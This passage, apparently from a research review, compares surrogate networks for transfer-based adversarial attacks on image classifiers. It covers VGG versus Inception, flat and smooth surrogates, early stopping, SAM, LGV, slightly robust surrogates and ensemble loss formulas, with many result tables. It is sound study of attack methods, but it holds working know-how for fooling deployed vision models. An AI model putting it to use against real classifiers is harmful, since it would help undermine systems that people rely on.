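They recommend testing a new network with at least one surrogate that has a high CKA score and one that has a low score, because similar surrogates may all reveal the same weaknesses. They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35, but report that most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, so few pairs would meet either threshold. They rely on an earlier study by Klause and Bunzel for evidence that CKA helps to predict transfer. An outside attacker could not use the method directly, since it requires the target's activations.

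*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares two systems by replacing each one's full gradient with a map whose entries have three possible values. For a classifier, each entry is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the gradient, or 0 if the gradient's size is at most $10^{-5}$. The similarity of the two systems is the average cosine between their maps over 100 images. Gradients of (10, 1, 0) and (1, 10, 0) have a cosine of 0.20, but their maps are both (1, 1, 0) and have a cosine of 1. The measure therefore suits attacks that use only the gradient's sign.

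The paper recommends a surrogate with a small set of sensitive pixels, since changes to other pixels may have no effect on the target. The evidence for this comes mainly from defences that clean an image before classification. Adversarial examples made with a weak defence of this kind as the surrogate transferred poorly to a stronger one.

The classifier tests show that adversarial examples can transfer poorly even between networks with the same architecture. At a budget of 4 levels, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and examples from the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. Among adversarially trained networks, examples from Swin-B, a vision transformer, fooled ViT-B on 13.6% of images, while those from ViT-B fooled Swin-B on 5.4%. Dividing each rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the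 same target gives 0.32 and 0.17, so the targets' differing vulnerability explains only part of the gap.

These maps may be less useful for VGG and Inception networks with standard training. The researchers found that adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar parts of an image, whereas those with standard training produced noisy maps that agreed only weakly.

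## Training and smoothness of the surrogate

Most comparisons of VGG and Inception use published weights, so the results reflect each network's training as well as its architecture. The training differed at least in label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced with Inception-v3, a year after VGG appeared. If such choices matter as much as architecture, part of VGG's lead over Inception-v3 may come from differences in training. Researchers can test this by training one architecture in several ways and comparing the resulting models as surrogates.

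### Smoothness and flatness

A network is smooth if its loss gradient changes little when the image changes and the weights stay fixed. It is flat if its training loss changes little when the weights change and the images stay fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measure smoothness by

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2 J(x,y)\right)\right]$$

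The Hessian $\nabla_x^2 J$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. A lower average $\lambda_{\max}$ over images means a smoother network. The corresponding measure of flatness uses the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights.

A model's loss can have different curvature in its input and its weights. For example, if a model has one weight $w$, one input $x$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, the second derivative is $w^2$ with respect to the input and $x^2$ with respect to the weight. The curvature is therefore 9 in the input and 1 in the weight when $w = 3$ and $x = 1$, and these values swap when $w = 1$ and $x = 3$.

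Smoothness matters to an attacker because the gradient of the loss $J$ after a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$ is roughly $\nabla_x J(x) + \nabla_x^2 J(x)\,\delta$. On a smooth surrogate the second term is small, so the later steps of an iterated attack stay close to the original direction. The attack overfits more easily to a rough surrogate.

A smooth surrogate can still give the attack a direction that works poorly on the target, so Zhang and colleagues study smoothness together with gradient similarity. They prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises as the surrogate becomes smoother and as the two networks' gradients become more similar. Because it is based on the image where the gradients are least similar, the bound identifies relevant quantities but does not predict actual transfer rates.

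### Stopping the training early

In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved a copy of each surrogate after every epoch, or pass through the training images. They called the copy with the lowest loss on held-out images fully trained, and earlier copies undertrained. Full training took between 80 and 89 epochs. When the surrogate and target were both ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made with copies from about epochs 20 to 40 transferred best at almost every stage of the target's training.

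The table gives some of their ImageNet results for MI-FGSM with a budget of about 13 levels. The figures are the target models' remaining accuracy in percent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. SENet-18 is a smaller relative of SENet-154.

| Surrogate | Training | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Full | 19.6 | 21.6 | 21.8 |
| GoogLeNet | Stopped early | 12.3 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
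| DenseNet-121 | Full | 17.1 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | Stopped early | 5.3 | 6.0 | 11.3 |

With full training, DenseNet-121 was a better surrogate than GoogLeNet on all three targets. An undertrained GoogLeNet beat the fully trained DenseNet-121 on all three, so a difference in training was enough to reverse the ranking. When training stopped early for both networks, DenseNet-121 led again, by an average of 6 points, up from 2 with full training.

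The benefit depended on the architecture. Stopping early did not help MobileNet-v2 as a surrogate against DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121's accuracy under attack was 31.5% with the undertrained surrogate and 29.6% with the fully trained one. The figures for undertrained surrogates are from the best intermediate epoch, which an attacker would have to find. Miller and Vosoughi report that the same epoch was best for all targets with every attack but one, so an attacker could look for it by testing on other networks.

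In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon traced the effect to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. Transfer to each of nine targets peaked between epochs 51 and 55. When they repeated the training with a single cut at a different epoch, the peak moved with the cut, except when the cut came at epoch 25, before the early rapid learning had finished. With no cut, transfer levelled off without a peak.

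The weights also became flatter immediately after each cut. As training continued, the flatness slowly disappeared and transfer declined.

Benz and colleagues, among others, have proposed a rival explanation in which networks learn robust features before non-robust ones, so a surrogate stopped early relies more on robust features. To test this, Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust features. If this explanation were right, transfer from surrogates trained on the non-robust version should have kept improving with training. Instead, it peaked at around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined, as it did for the robust version and for ordinary CIFAR-10.

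### Training for flat weights

If flatness causes the improvement, training for it directly should help more than stopping early. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by lowering the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert v \rVert_2 \leq \rho} L(w + v)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $v$ is a change to the weights. On CIFAR-10, attacks transferred from ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 56.7% after ordinary training, 70.5% at the best epoch and 79.7% with SAM. Gubri and colleagues then raised $\rho$ from the usual 0.05 to 0.4, a variant they call RFN, and transfer improved further. The larger $\rho$ made the surrogate less accurate on ordinary images, so higher accuracy cannot explain the gain.

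Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) had earlier reached flatter weights in *LGV* by training an already trained ResNet-50 for a few more epochs at a high, constant learning rate. They saved the weights four times per epoch and used a different saved set at each step of the attack, so each step took no more computation than in an attack on one network. The success rate rose from 16.6% to 67.8% on VGG-19, from 10.4% to 58.1% on GoogLeNet and from 5.3% to 25.3% on Inception-v3.

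LGV both reaches flatter weights and attacks many versions of the network. Gubri and colleagues separated these effects by averaging the saved weights into a single network. That network reached 42.4%, 31.5% and 12.2% on the same three targets, achieving between a third and a half of the full gain. The rest seems to come from the variety among the saved versions.

The later paper compared these surrogates, all ResNet-50 networks, under the same conditions. The attack was I-FGSM with 50 steps and a perturbation budget of only 4 levels. The figures are success rates in percent on ImageNet images that every target model had classified correctly.

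| Training of the surrogate | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full | 16.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 18.4 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| LGV, averaged weights | 40.9 | 28.3 | 15.1 |
| LGV, separate weights | 64.4 | 49.3 | 28.8 |
| RFN | 58.2 | 37.9 | 20.5 |
| Slight adversarial training | 48.1 | 47.9 | 40.8 |

Early stopping helped far less here than on CIFAR-10, where it had raised the success rate on VGG-19 from 26.3% to 44.3%. RFN and LGV were the most effective methods on VGG-19. Slight adversarial training, a method from an earlier study, was the most effective on Inception-v3, where it worked almost as well as it did on VGG-19.

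The 2022 paper explains the benefit of flatness by a misalignment between surrogate and target. If the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, an adversarial image on a broad peak of the surrogate's loss should still have a high loss on the target. For example, suppose the loss falls by $\frac{1}{2}hd^2$ at distance $d$ from the peak, and the target's surface is shifted by 1. The image's loss on the target is then 0.5 below the peak if the peak is broad ($h = 1$) and 4 below if it is sharp ($h = 8$). This explanation requires that flatness of the loss in the weights produce broad peaks in the input, which is a separate claim about smoothness.

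Gubri and colleagues also argue that their results make skip connections look less important for transfer. Adding the Skip Gradient Method to LGV lowered success on residual targets, for example from 95.4% to 86.9% on another ResNet-50. But it raised success on Inception-v3 from 25.3% to 31.7% and on GoogLeNet from 58.1% to 61.5%, so their argument is weaker for targets unlike the surrogate.

### Smoothness and alignment can conflict

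Zhang and colleagues trained the same surrogate architecture in many ways and measured smoothness and gradient alignment. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, for PGD with a ResNet-18 surrogate on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8 pixel levels.

| Training of the surrogate | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 80.1 |
| Label smoothing | 44.8 | 47.6 |
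| Mixup | 49.1 | 59.2 |
| Adversarial training | 82.7 | 84.7 |
| Input gradient penalty | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| SAM | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| SAM with input Jacobian penalty | 96.6 | 98.3 |

Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. The gradient penalty increases the training loss by the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, and the Jacobian penalty does the same with the derivatives of the logits. Label smoothing and mixup are shown at the mildest of five settings.

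The penalties on input derivatives made the surrogate much smoother than SAM did, yet SAM usually transferred better on CIFAR-10. SAM's advantage was that its gradients aligned better than an ordinary network's with those of networks trained in every other way. This casts some doubt on the misalignment account, since SAM may help by turning the gradient toward a more widely shared direction and not only by broadening the peaks. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, both input penalties generally beat SAM, so neither smoothness nor flatness alone predicts the ranking of the surrogates on both datasets.

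The conflict is clearest with label smoothing, which made the surrogate smoother but reduced its success on VGG-16 by 27 points and on Inception-v3 by 33. At its mildest setting, training gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 and divided the remaining 0.1 among the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of transfer to poorer alignment. They hypothesize that training on altered images or labels turns a network's gradient away from those of networks trained on the originals. Mixup, which changes both images and labels, also reduced alignment. Cutout, which hides part of each image but keeps its label, did much less harm at its mildest setting.

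The same reduction appeared on ImageNette, where adversarial examples made with a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 28.7% of images when the ResNet-50 had ordinary training and on 13.2% when it was trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing had this effect even though it was used only during fine-tuning, on networks already trained on ImageNet.

These results suggest that label smoothing makes Inception-v3 a worse surrogate, but the evidence is indirect because the surrogates tested were residual networks. Label smoothing also cannot explain why GoogLeNet's universal pattern transferred less well than VGG-16's in 2016, since GoogLeNet predates label smoothing. Training Inception-v3 with and without label smoothing and comparing both versions with VGG on unrelated targets would test the effect directly.

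### Training effects beside the VGG–Inception gap

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, VGG-19 beat Inception-v3 as a surrogate by 2.5 points with I-FGSM and by 10.3 with the combined attack. The VGG-16 universal pattern beat GoogLeNet's by 15.7 points on targets outside both families. By comparison, the best single retrained ResNet-50 in the ImageNet table gained 42 points on VGG-19, 38 on GoogLeNet and 33 on Inception-v3. The attacks and budgets differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but training can clearly change transfer by more than the usual difference between the two families.

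Training did not necessarily cause that difference. The largest gains came from SAM and adversarial training, neither of which is part of the standard recipe for VGG or Inception weights. SAM did not exist when Google and the Oxford group trained those networks. The effects of more ordinary choices varied widely. Early stopping on ImageNet had an effect of 1 to 2 points, while label smoothing had an effect of 15 or more.

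Training every architecture with the same recipe would not necessarily make the comparison fair. In Ravikumar and colleagues' tests, switching from SGD to Adam raised PGD transfer between copies of ResNet-18 but lowered it between copies of VGG-11. If the best recipe depends on the architecture, a single shared recipe will favour some surrogates. A fair comparison would involve training VGG-16 and Inception-v3 with several recipes each and comparing their average and best results.

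### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training can improve a surrogate if the training is weak enough. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained to resist changes up to a given Euclidean length. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 levels, using the same targeted logit loss, momentum and random resizing as Zhao, Liu and Larson. The table gives the percentage of images that each target network assigned to the chosen label.

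| Loss used in the attack | Length in training | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Xception | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 (ordinary) | 40.0 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 77.9 |
| Logit | 0.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 84.0 |
| Logit | 1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 56.1 | 67.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0 (ordinary) | 9.6 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 40.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 59.4 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 78.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 60.4 | 69.9 |

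On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224×224 image by 16 levels gives a change of length about 24. Training against changes of length 0.1, about 240 times shorter, nearly doubled the success rate on VGG-16 with the logit loss. The best amount of robustness depended on the loss. With cross-entropy, the more robust surrogate did better on VGG-16, Inception-v3 and Xception, and worse only on DenseNet-121.

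The ordinary surrogate reached 43.6% on Inception-v3, whereas ResNet-50 reached 10.9% in *Logit Margin Matters* with a similar attack. On VGG-16, the ordinary surrogate did worse, reaching 40.0% compared with 62.4% for ResNet-50 in *Logit Margin Matters*. Different weights for the surrogates or targets could explain these discrepancies, as could small differences in how the two studies resized images.

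Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, while a highly robust one does not use many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use. They tested this with adversarial images made to match another image's activations in the surrogate's second-to-last layer. The match transferred to other networks better from slightly robust surrogates than from ordinary or highly robust ones.

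Zhang and colleagues explain the same rise and fall through smoothness and alignment. Adversarial training penalises the increase in loss that a change of length $\epsilon$ can cause. If the loss is at a minimum at the original image, this increase is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \leq \epsilon} J(x+\delta,y) - J(x,y) \approx \frac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2 J(x,y)\right)\epsilon^2$$

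Lowering it therefore lowers the curvature. In their measurements, smoothness improved rapidly at small $\epsilon$ and then levelled off, while alignment with ordinary targets kept falling. Transfer improved as long as the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of alignment. This account is compatible with that of Springer and colleagues, since a network that stops using the target's features will probably also have a gradient less similar to the target's.

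### Two recent studies of adversarially trained surrogates

Two large studies from late 2025 seem to disagree about whether adversarial training makes a better surrogate. In December, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reported in *Defense That Attacks* that it does. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and chose four small ones as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack had a budget of 16 levels and combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the original. Under attack, ordinary targets had an average accuracy of 32.88% with ordinary surrogates and 26.58% with adversarially trained surrogates.

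The average conceals large differences between architectures. The table gives the mean accuracy of the eight ordinary targets in percent for each surrogate.

| Surrogate | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| MobileNet | 40.0 | 28.2 |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2 | 34.9 |

Adversarial training improved every surrogate, by 3 to 12 points. But the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 did better than the adversarially trained versions of the other three, so architecture mattered more on these targets. In 5 of the 32 pairings of surrogate and ordinary target, the ordinary surrogate transferred better. These included DenseNet-121 against DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 against EfficientNet-B7 and ViT-Tiny against ViT-Base, where the surrogate and target were closely related.

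Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on 181 networks in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their resistance to a strong white-box attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as surrogates against the other defended networks. They found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred, as the correlation ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack.

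This finding is compatible with the December result. All ten surrogates in the December test had a defence, so it compared more robust surrogates with less robust ones, whereas Awad and colleagues compared adversarial training with none. All the targets in the December test had defences too. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the test could have missed a moderate link.

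The real conflict is in the November study's comparison of defended and undefended surrogates. The table gives the targets' error rates in percent, averaged over the nine attacks. The ranges cover three defended surrogates of low, medium and high robustness.

| Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 20.7–28.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 19.4–21.3 |
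| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 29.6–32.4 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 31.8–32.7 |

Undefended surrogates were far better against undefended targets, the opposite of the December result. The perturbation budgets probably explain the difference. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of 2 levels and then attacked with changes of 16. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark that tests defences against changes of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, and attacked with the same budgets. Their attacks were therefore no larger than the changes the defended networks were meant to withstand, and may often have failed on the surrogate itself.

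Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation. On ImageNette, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a better surrogate than an ordinary one for attacking VGG-16, and its advantage grew with the attack budget, from 3.5 points at 4 levels to 23 at 8 and 35 at 16.

Awad and colleagues compared two versions of each architecture, while Fenaux and colleagues used different networks for the defended and undefended surrogates, so architecture may account for part of the gap Fenaux and colleagues found. Their LGV results suggest that training accounts for much of it. LGV continues training the surrogate on ordinary images, which probably removes some of its robustness. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV produced an error rate of 95.5% on undefended targets, compared with 19.7% for AutoAttack, a strong standard attack that leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged.

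The December study bears only indirectly on VGG and Inception, because its 36 architectures include neither. It is most relevant to the adversarially trained Inception networks that many papers use as targets. Against adversarially trained targets, the four ordinary surrogates in Awad and colleagues' tests differed by only about 4 points, while adversarial training improved each of them by 28 to 38 points. If the same holds for the Inception targets, which were trained with other forms of adversarial training, a surrogate's success against them depends much more on how it was trained than on whether it is a VGG or an Inception network.

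## Combining VGG, Inception and other surrogates

An attacker can also use VGG, Inception and residual networks together in an ensemble attack, which computes one adversarial example on several surrogates at once. The attacker hopes that an image that fools all of them will also fool an unknown target. The attack's success depends partly on how the attacker combines the networks and how much they differ.

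### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

Suppose the attacker has $K$ surrogates. Surrogate $k$ has logits $Z_k(x)$, probabilities $F_k(x)$ and a weight $w_k$. The weights are not negative and add up to 1, so each is $1/K$ in a plain average. The attacker can average the probabilities, the logits or the losses:

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F_k(x)_y$$

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log \, \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k Z_k(x)\right)_y$$

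$$J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log F_k(x)_y$$

An ordinary attack such as MI-FGSM then uses the combined loss instead of a single network's loss. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first formula, and Dong and colleagues added the other two.

The formulas differ in how strongly the attack pushes on each network. The chain rule gives the gradient of the combined loss with respect to the logits of surrogate $k$:

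| Average of | Gradient for surrogate $k$ |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | $w_k \, \dfrac{F_k(x)_y}{\bar F_y} \, (F_k(x) - e_y)$ |
| Logits | $w_k \, (\tilde F - e_y)$ |
| Losses | $w_k \, (F_k(x) - e_y)$ |

Here $\bar F_y$ is the average probability of the correct label, and $\tilde F$ is the softmax of the average logits. Take two networks, two labels and equal weights. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and network B, which the attack has already fooled, gives it 0.10. The push on each network is the rate at which the combined loss rises as the gap between that network's two logits shrinks:

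| Average of | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| Logits | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| Losses | 0.005 | 0.450 |

Averaging losses gives 90 times as much weight to the network that is already wrong as to the one the attacker still has to fool, while averaging logits weights both equally. However, logit ranges differ between networks, so a network with large logits can dominate the average.

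Dong and colleagues preferred averaging logits because logits preserve the logarithmic relationships between predicted probabilities. This also worked better than the other two averages in their experiments, according to *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020). They used the same combination in their winning entry to the NIPS contest, according to the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

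*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) ranks combining the surrogates' logits above combining their probabilities, and both above combining their losses. It ranks using one surrogate's loss at a time above all three. Part of its argument is that logits give a larger gradient, but size alone should not matter in MI-FGSM, which rescales the gradient and then keeps only signs. The paper also uses the networks' average probability where the logit formula requires the softmax of their average logits. In the example, the average probability is 0.55 and the softmax is 0.77.

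### Shared and model-specific directions

Liu and colleagues give an example of a perturbation that works on only one network. They mapped how five networks labelled a photograph of an anemone fish as they shifted it along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction. The region where VGG-16 gave the correct label contained a small hole where it gave a wrong one. The other four networks did not have this hole. An attack on VGG-16 alone could end in the hole, but an attack that also has to fool the other networks could not.

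The linear approximation from the section on similarity shows how averaging helps. Suppose all gradients have the same length, every pair of surrogates has a cosine of $\rho$, and each surrogate has a cosine of $\tau$ with the target. The average of the $K$ surrogate gradients then has the following cosine with the target's gradient:

$$\cos\theta = \tau\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

The table uses $\tau = 0.05$:

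| Cosine between surrogates | 1 surrogate | 4 surrogates | 20 surrogates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.071 |

An average of four dissimilar surrogates aligns better with the target than an average of any number of similar ones, if each surrogate is equally close to the target. Averaging partly cancels the components that the surrogates don't share but keeps those they do, and similar surrogates share components that the target may lack.

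Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly orthogonal for most images, even among the three residual networks. They took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that transfer comes from shared directions. But even a cosine close to zero can be well above chance for images of this size. They also suggested that the gradient of a four-network ensemble would be almost orthogonal to each member's gradient. If the four gradients are orthogonal and equally long, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so the suggestion could hold only if the lengths differed greatly.

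### VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three residual networks

Liu and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. Their main attack ran for 100 steps with the Adam optimizer. They did not limit the change to each pixel, but measured the root mean square change, which was about 23 levels for attacks on a single network. These perturbations were larger than usual, since a limit of 16 levels per pixel keeps the root mean square change at or below 16. Random noise of about this size fooled GoogLeNet on 33% of images, VGG-16 on 26% and the residual networks on 14% to 22%.

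The table gives the percentage of untargeted adversarial images that fooled each target:

| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | – | 79 | 79 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | – | 79 | 82 |
| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | – | 95 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | – |

On the three residual targets, VGG-16 averaged 81% and GoogLeNet 63%, which agrees with most direct comparisons of the two families. The gap shrank to 5 points (83% against 78%) when the researchers took a single step along the gradient. Adversarial examples from VGG-16 also transferred to residual networks about as well as examples from other residual networks did. The test used only 100 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

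Liu and colleagues left out each of five networks in turn, computed adversarial examples on an ensemble of the other four, and tested them on the one left out. The table compares each ensemble with the best single surrogate for the same target. The untargeted columns show the percentage of images that fooled the target, and the targeted columns show the percentage that the target assigned to the chosen label.

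| Target left out | Untargeted, best single | Untargeted, ensemble | Targeted, best single | Targeted, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81 | 100 | 5 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 87 | 99 | 2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 98 | 2 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 81 | 94 | 2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 95 | 95 | 1 | 11 |

The untargeted ensembles achieved these rates with smaller changes than the single surrogates, about 17 levels instead of 23. GoogLeNet is an exception to the gain in success rate, because VGG-16 alone already fooled it on 95% of images. (The paper's text says that targets kept an accuracy of at least 12% against every single surrogate, but its own table gives 5% for this pair.)

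In targeted attacks, almost no single surrogate worked, even with changes of about 31 levels, while the ensembles succeeded on 11% to 46% of images with changes of similar size. The residual networks were the easiest targets, probably because the ensemble used against each one included two other residual networks. The ensembles used against VGG-16 and GoogLeNet contained no close relative of the target.

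Part of this contrast came from the attack. In *Logit Margin Matters*, targeted examples made on ResNet-50 alone transferred well to VGG-16, so targeted transfer does not require an ensemble. Liu and colleagues also found that with a weak attack of a single gradient step, targeted ensembles transferred no better than single surrogates. When they mapped a plane through one image along VGG-16's gradient, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on it, so most target labels could not be reached by moving within that plane.

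The targeted ensemble images did not always get the chosen label from the ensemble's own members. When VGG-16 was a member, it gave the chosen label on 97% to 99% of images, but the other members did so on only 63% to 90%. This can happen because the loss uses the average of the members' probabilities. If three of four members give the chosen label a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the combined loss is only 0.29 and the fourth network contributes no gradient. Liu and colleagues computed a separate Adam update for each network and added the four together, which should have reduced this imbalance because Adam rescales each network's gradient.

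### The 2026 benchmark

In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues measure how much additional surrogates help with a standard budget of 16 levels. They add VGG-16, Inception-v3 and the small network MobileNet-v2 to ResNet-50, and attack four vision transformers using untargeted MI-FGSM with ten steps. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Surrogates | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
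| ResNet-50 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 22.8 |
| All four | 32.2 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 54.4 |

The ensemble also fooled VGG-16 and Inception-v3 on nearly every image, but this no longer measures transfer because both networks are part of the ensemble. On the transformers, which are outside the ensemble, the mean success rate more than doubled.

The ensemble also requires four gradient computations per step instead of one. A better attack can improve a single surrogate's results with less computation. For example, random resizing raised ResNet-50's mean on the same transformers to 40.5%. The benchmark has no ensemble without VGG-16 or without Inception-v3, so their individual contributions cannot be determined from it.

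The ensemble helped much more against some defences than others. It raised the success rate from 17.9% to 63.0% against HGD, which cleans the image before classification, but only from 40.6% to 43.4% against an adversarially trained network. None of the four surrogates was adversarially trained. In tests by Awad and colleagues, adversarial training made surrogates much more effective against such networks.

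### Adaptive weights against plain averaging

Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weights are "suboptimal" and that methods that adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging. They cite four such methods. SVRE, from *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021), corrects the average gradient for variation between the surrogates. AdaEA adjusts the weights and reduces conflicts between gradients. SMER attacks the surrogates in random order and uses reinforcement learning to set their weights. CWA searches for flat regions of the loss where the surrogates' optima are close together.

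The paper's own results do not support the conclusion. The last column of the table is the published average over 13 networks, including the four surrogates.

| Method | Four transformers (%) | Five defences (%) | All 13 networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.4 | 50.4 | 66.8 |
| AdaEA | 54.1 | 51.5 | 67.1 |
| SVRE | 54.2 | 49.2 | 66.2 |
| SMER | 55.3 | 48.7 | 65.3 |
| CWA | 39.7 | 46.0 | 59.7 |

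Only AdaEA beats plain averaging overall, by 0.3 points, and it does slightly worse on the transformers. SMER is about a point better on the transformers but worse on the defences. With 1,000 images per target, such small differences are weak evidence, but CWA is clearly behind. The benchmark tests only one group of surrogates and ten steps, so these methods might do better with other ensembles or settings.

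More Bayesian Attack (MBA) performed clearly best, with 71.0% on the transformers and 56.6% on the defences. It fine-tunes a surrogate and attacks many versions of it with slightly different weights, rather than adapting weights between architectures.

The evidence for adaptive weighting is stronger when the attacker can query the target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) starts with equal weights, then queries the target with images computed using different weights. With 20 surrogates, its targeted attack succeeded almost every time within 50 queries. The target's responses show which weights work against it, information that a pure transfer attack lacks.

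### Number, diversity and failure

Adding surrogates usually raises the success rate. The query-based attack succeeded more often with 10 surrogates than with 4, and more often still with 20. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that success rose regularly with the number of surrogates on seven targets, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks that differed from the surrogates. But when the ensemble was small, the success rate varied widely with the choice of surrogates, so an attacker with three or four networks has reason to choose them carefully.

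The leave-one-out results for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet suggest that targeted success depends on how closely the surrogates are related to the target, as well as on how many there are. Each ensemble had four members, yet targeted success ranged from 11% to 46%. Some targets were also harder to fool than others, so similarity between surrogates and target may not explain the whole range. A cleaner test would keep the target and the number of surrogates fixed and compare, for example, a pair of VGG-16 and VGG-19 with a pair of VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

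Fine-tuning can produce better individual surrogates, as it did in Gubri and colleagues' LGV tests. This may explain why MBA succeeded even though versions of one network should be more alike than different architectures. Variety alone may do little. Ghost Networks, which randomly disables parts of a surrogate and alters its skip connections, averaged only a 24.7% success rate against the transformers. The benchmark's caption lists all four surrogates for every method, but Ghost Networks probably used only ResNet-50, since it fooled Inception-v3 on just 51.6% of images.

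Surrogates can also be too different to combine well. If their gradients point in opposing directions, a step that raises the loss on one lowers it on the other. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report this conflict between very different surrogates in attacks on object detectors. They also report that combining very similar surrogates added little.

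Ensembles failed most clearly in the benchmark's targeted tests. Plain averaging reached the chosen label on less than 1% of images for each of the four transformers, whereas the logit-loss attack on ResNet-50 alone averaged 10.8%. Assuming the ensemble had the same four members as in the untargeted tests, plain averaging was unreliable even on its own surrogates. It reached the chosen label on nearly every image for ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 but on only 40.4% for VGG-16. AdaEA was more uneven, reaching the chosen label on 78.2% of images for Inception-v3 and 0.5% for VGG-16. Adding networks does not help much when some of them contribute little to the attack. In Petrov and Hospedales' Carlini-Wagner tests, the ensembles ranked below every single network, which also shows that the attack has to suit the combination.

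### Ensemble adversarial training

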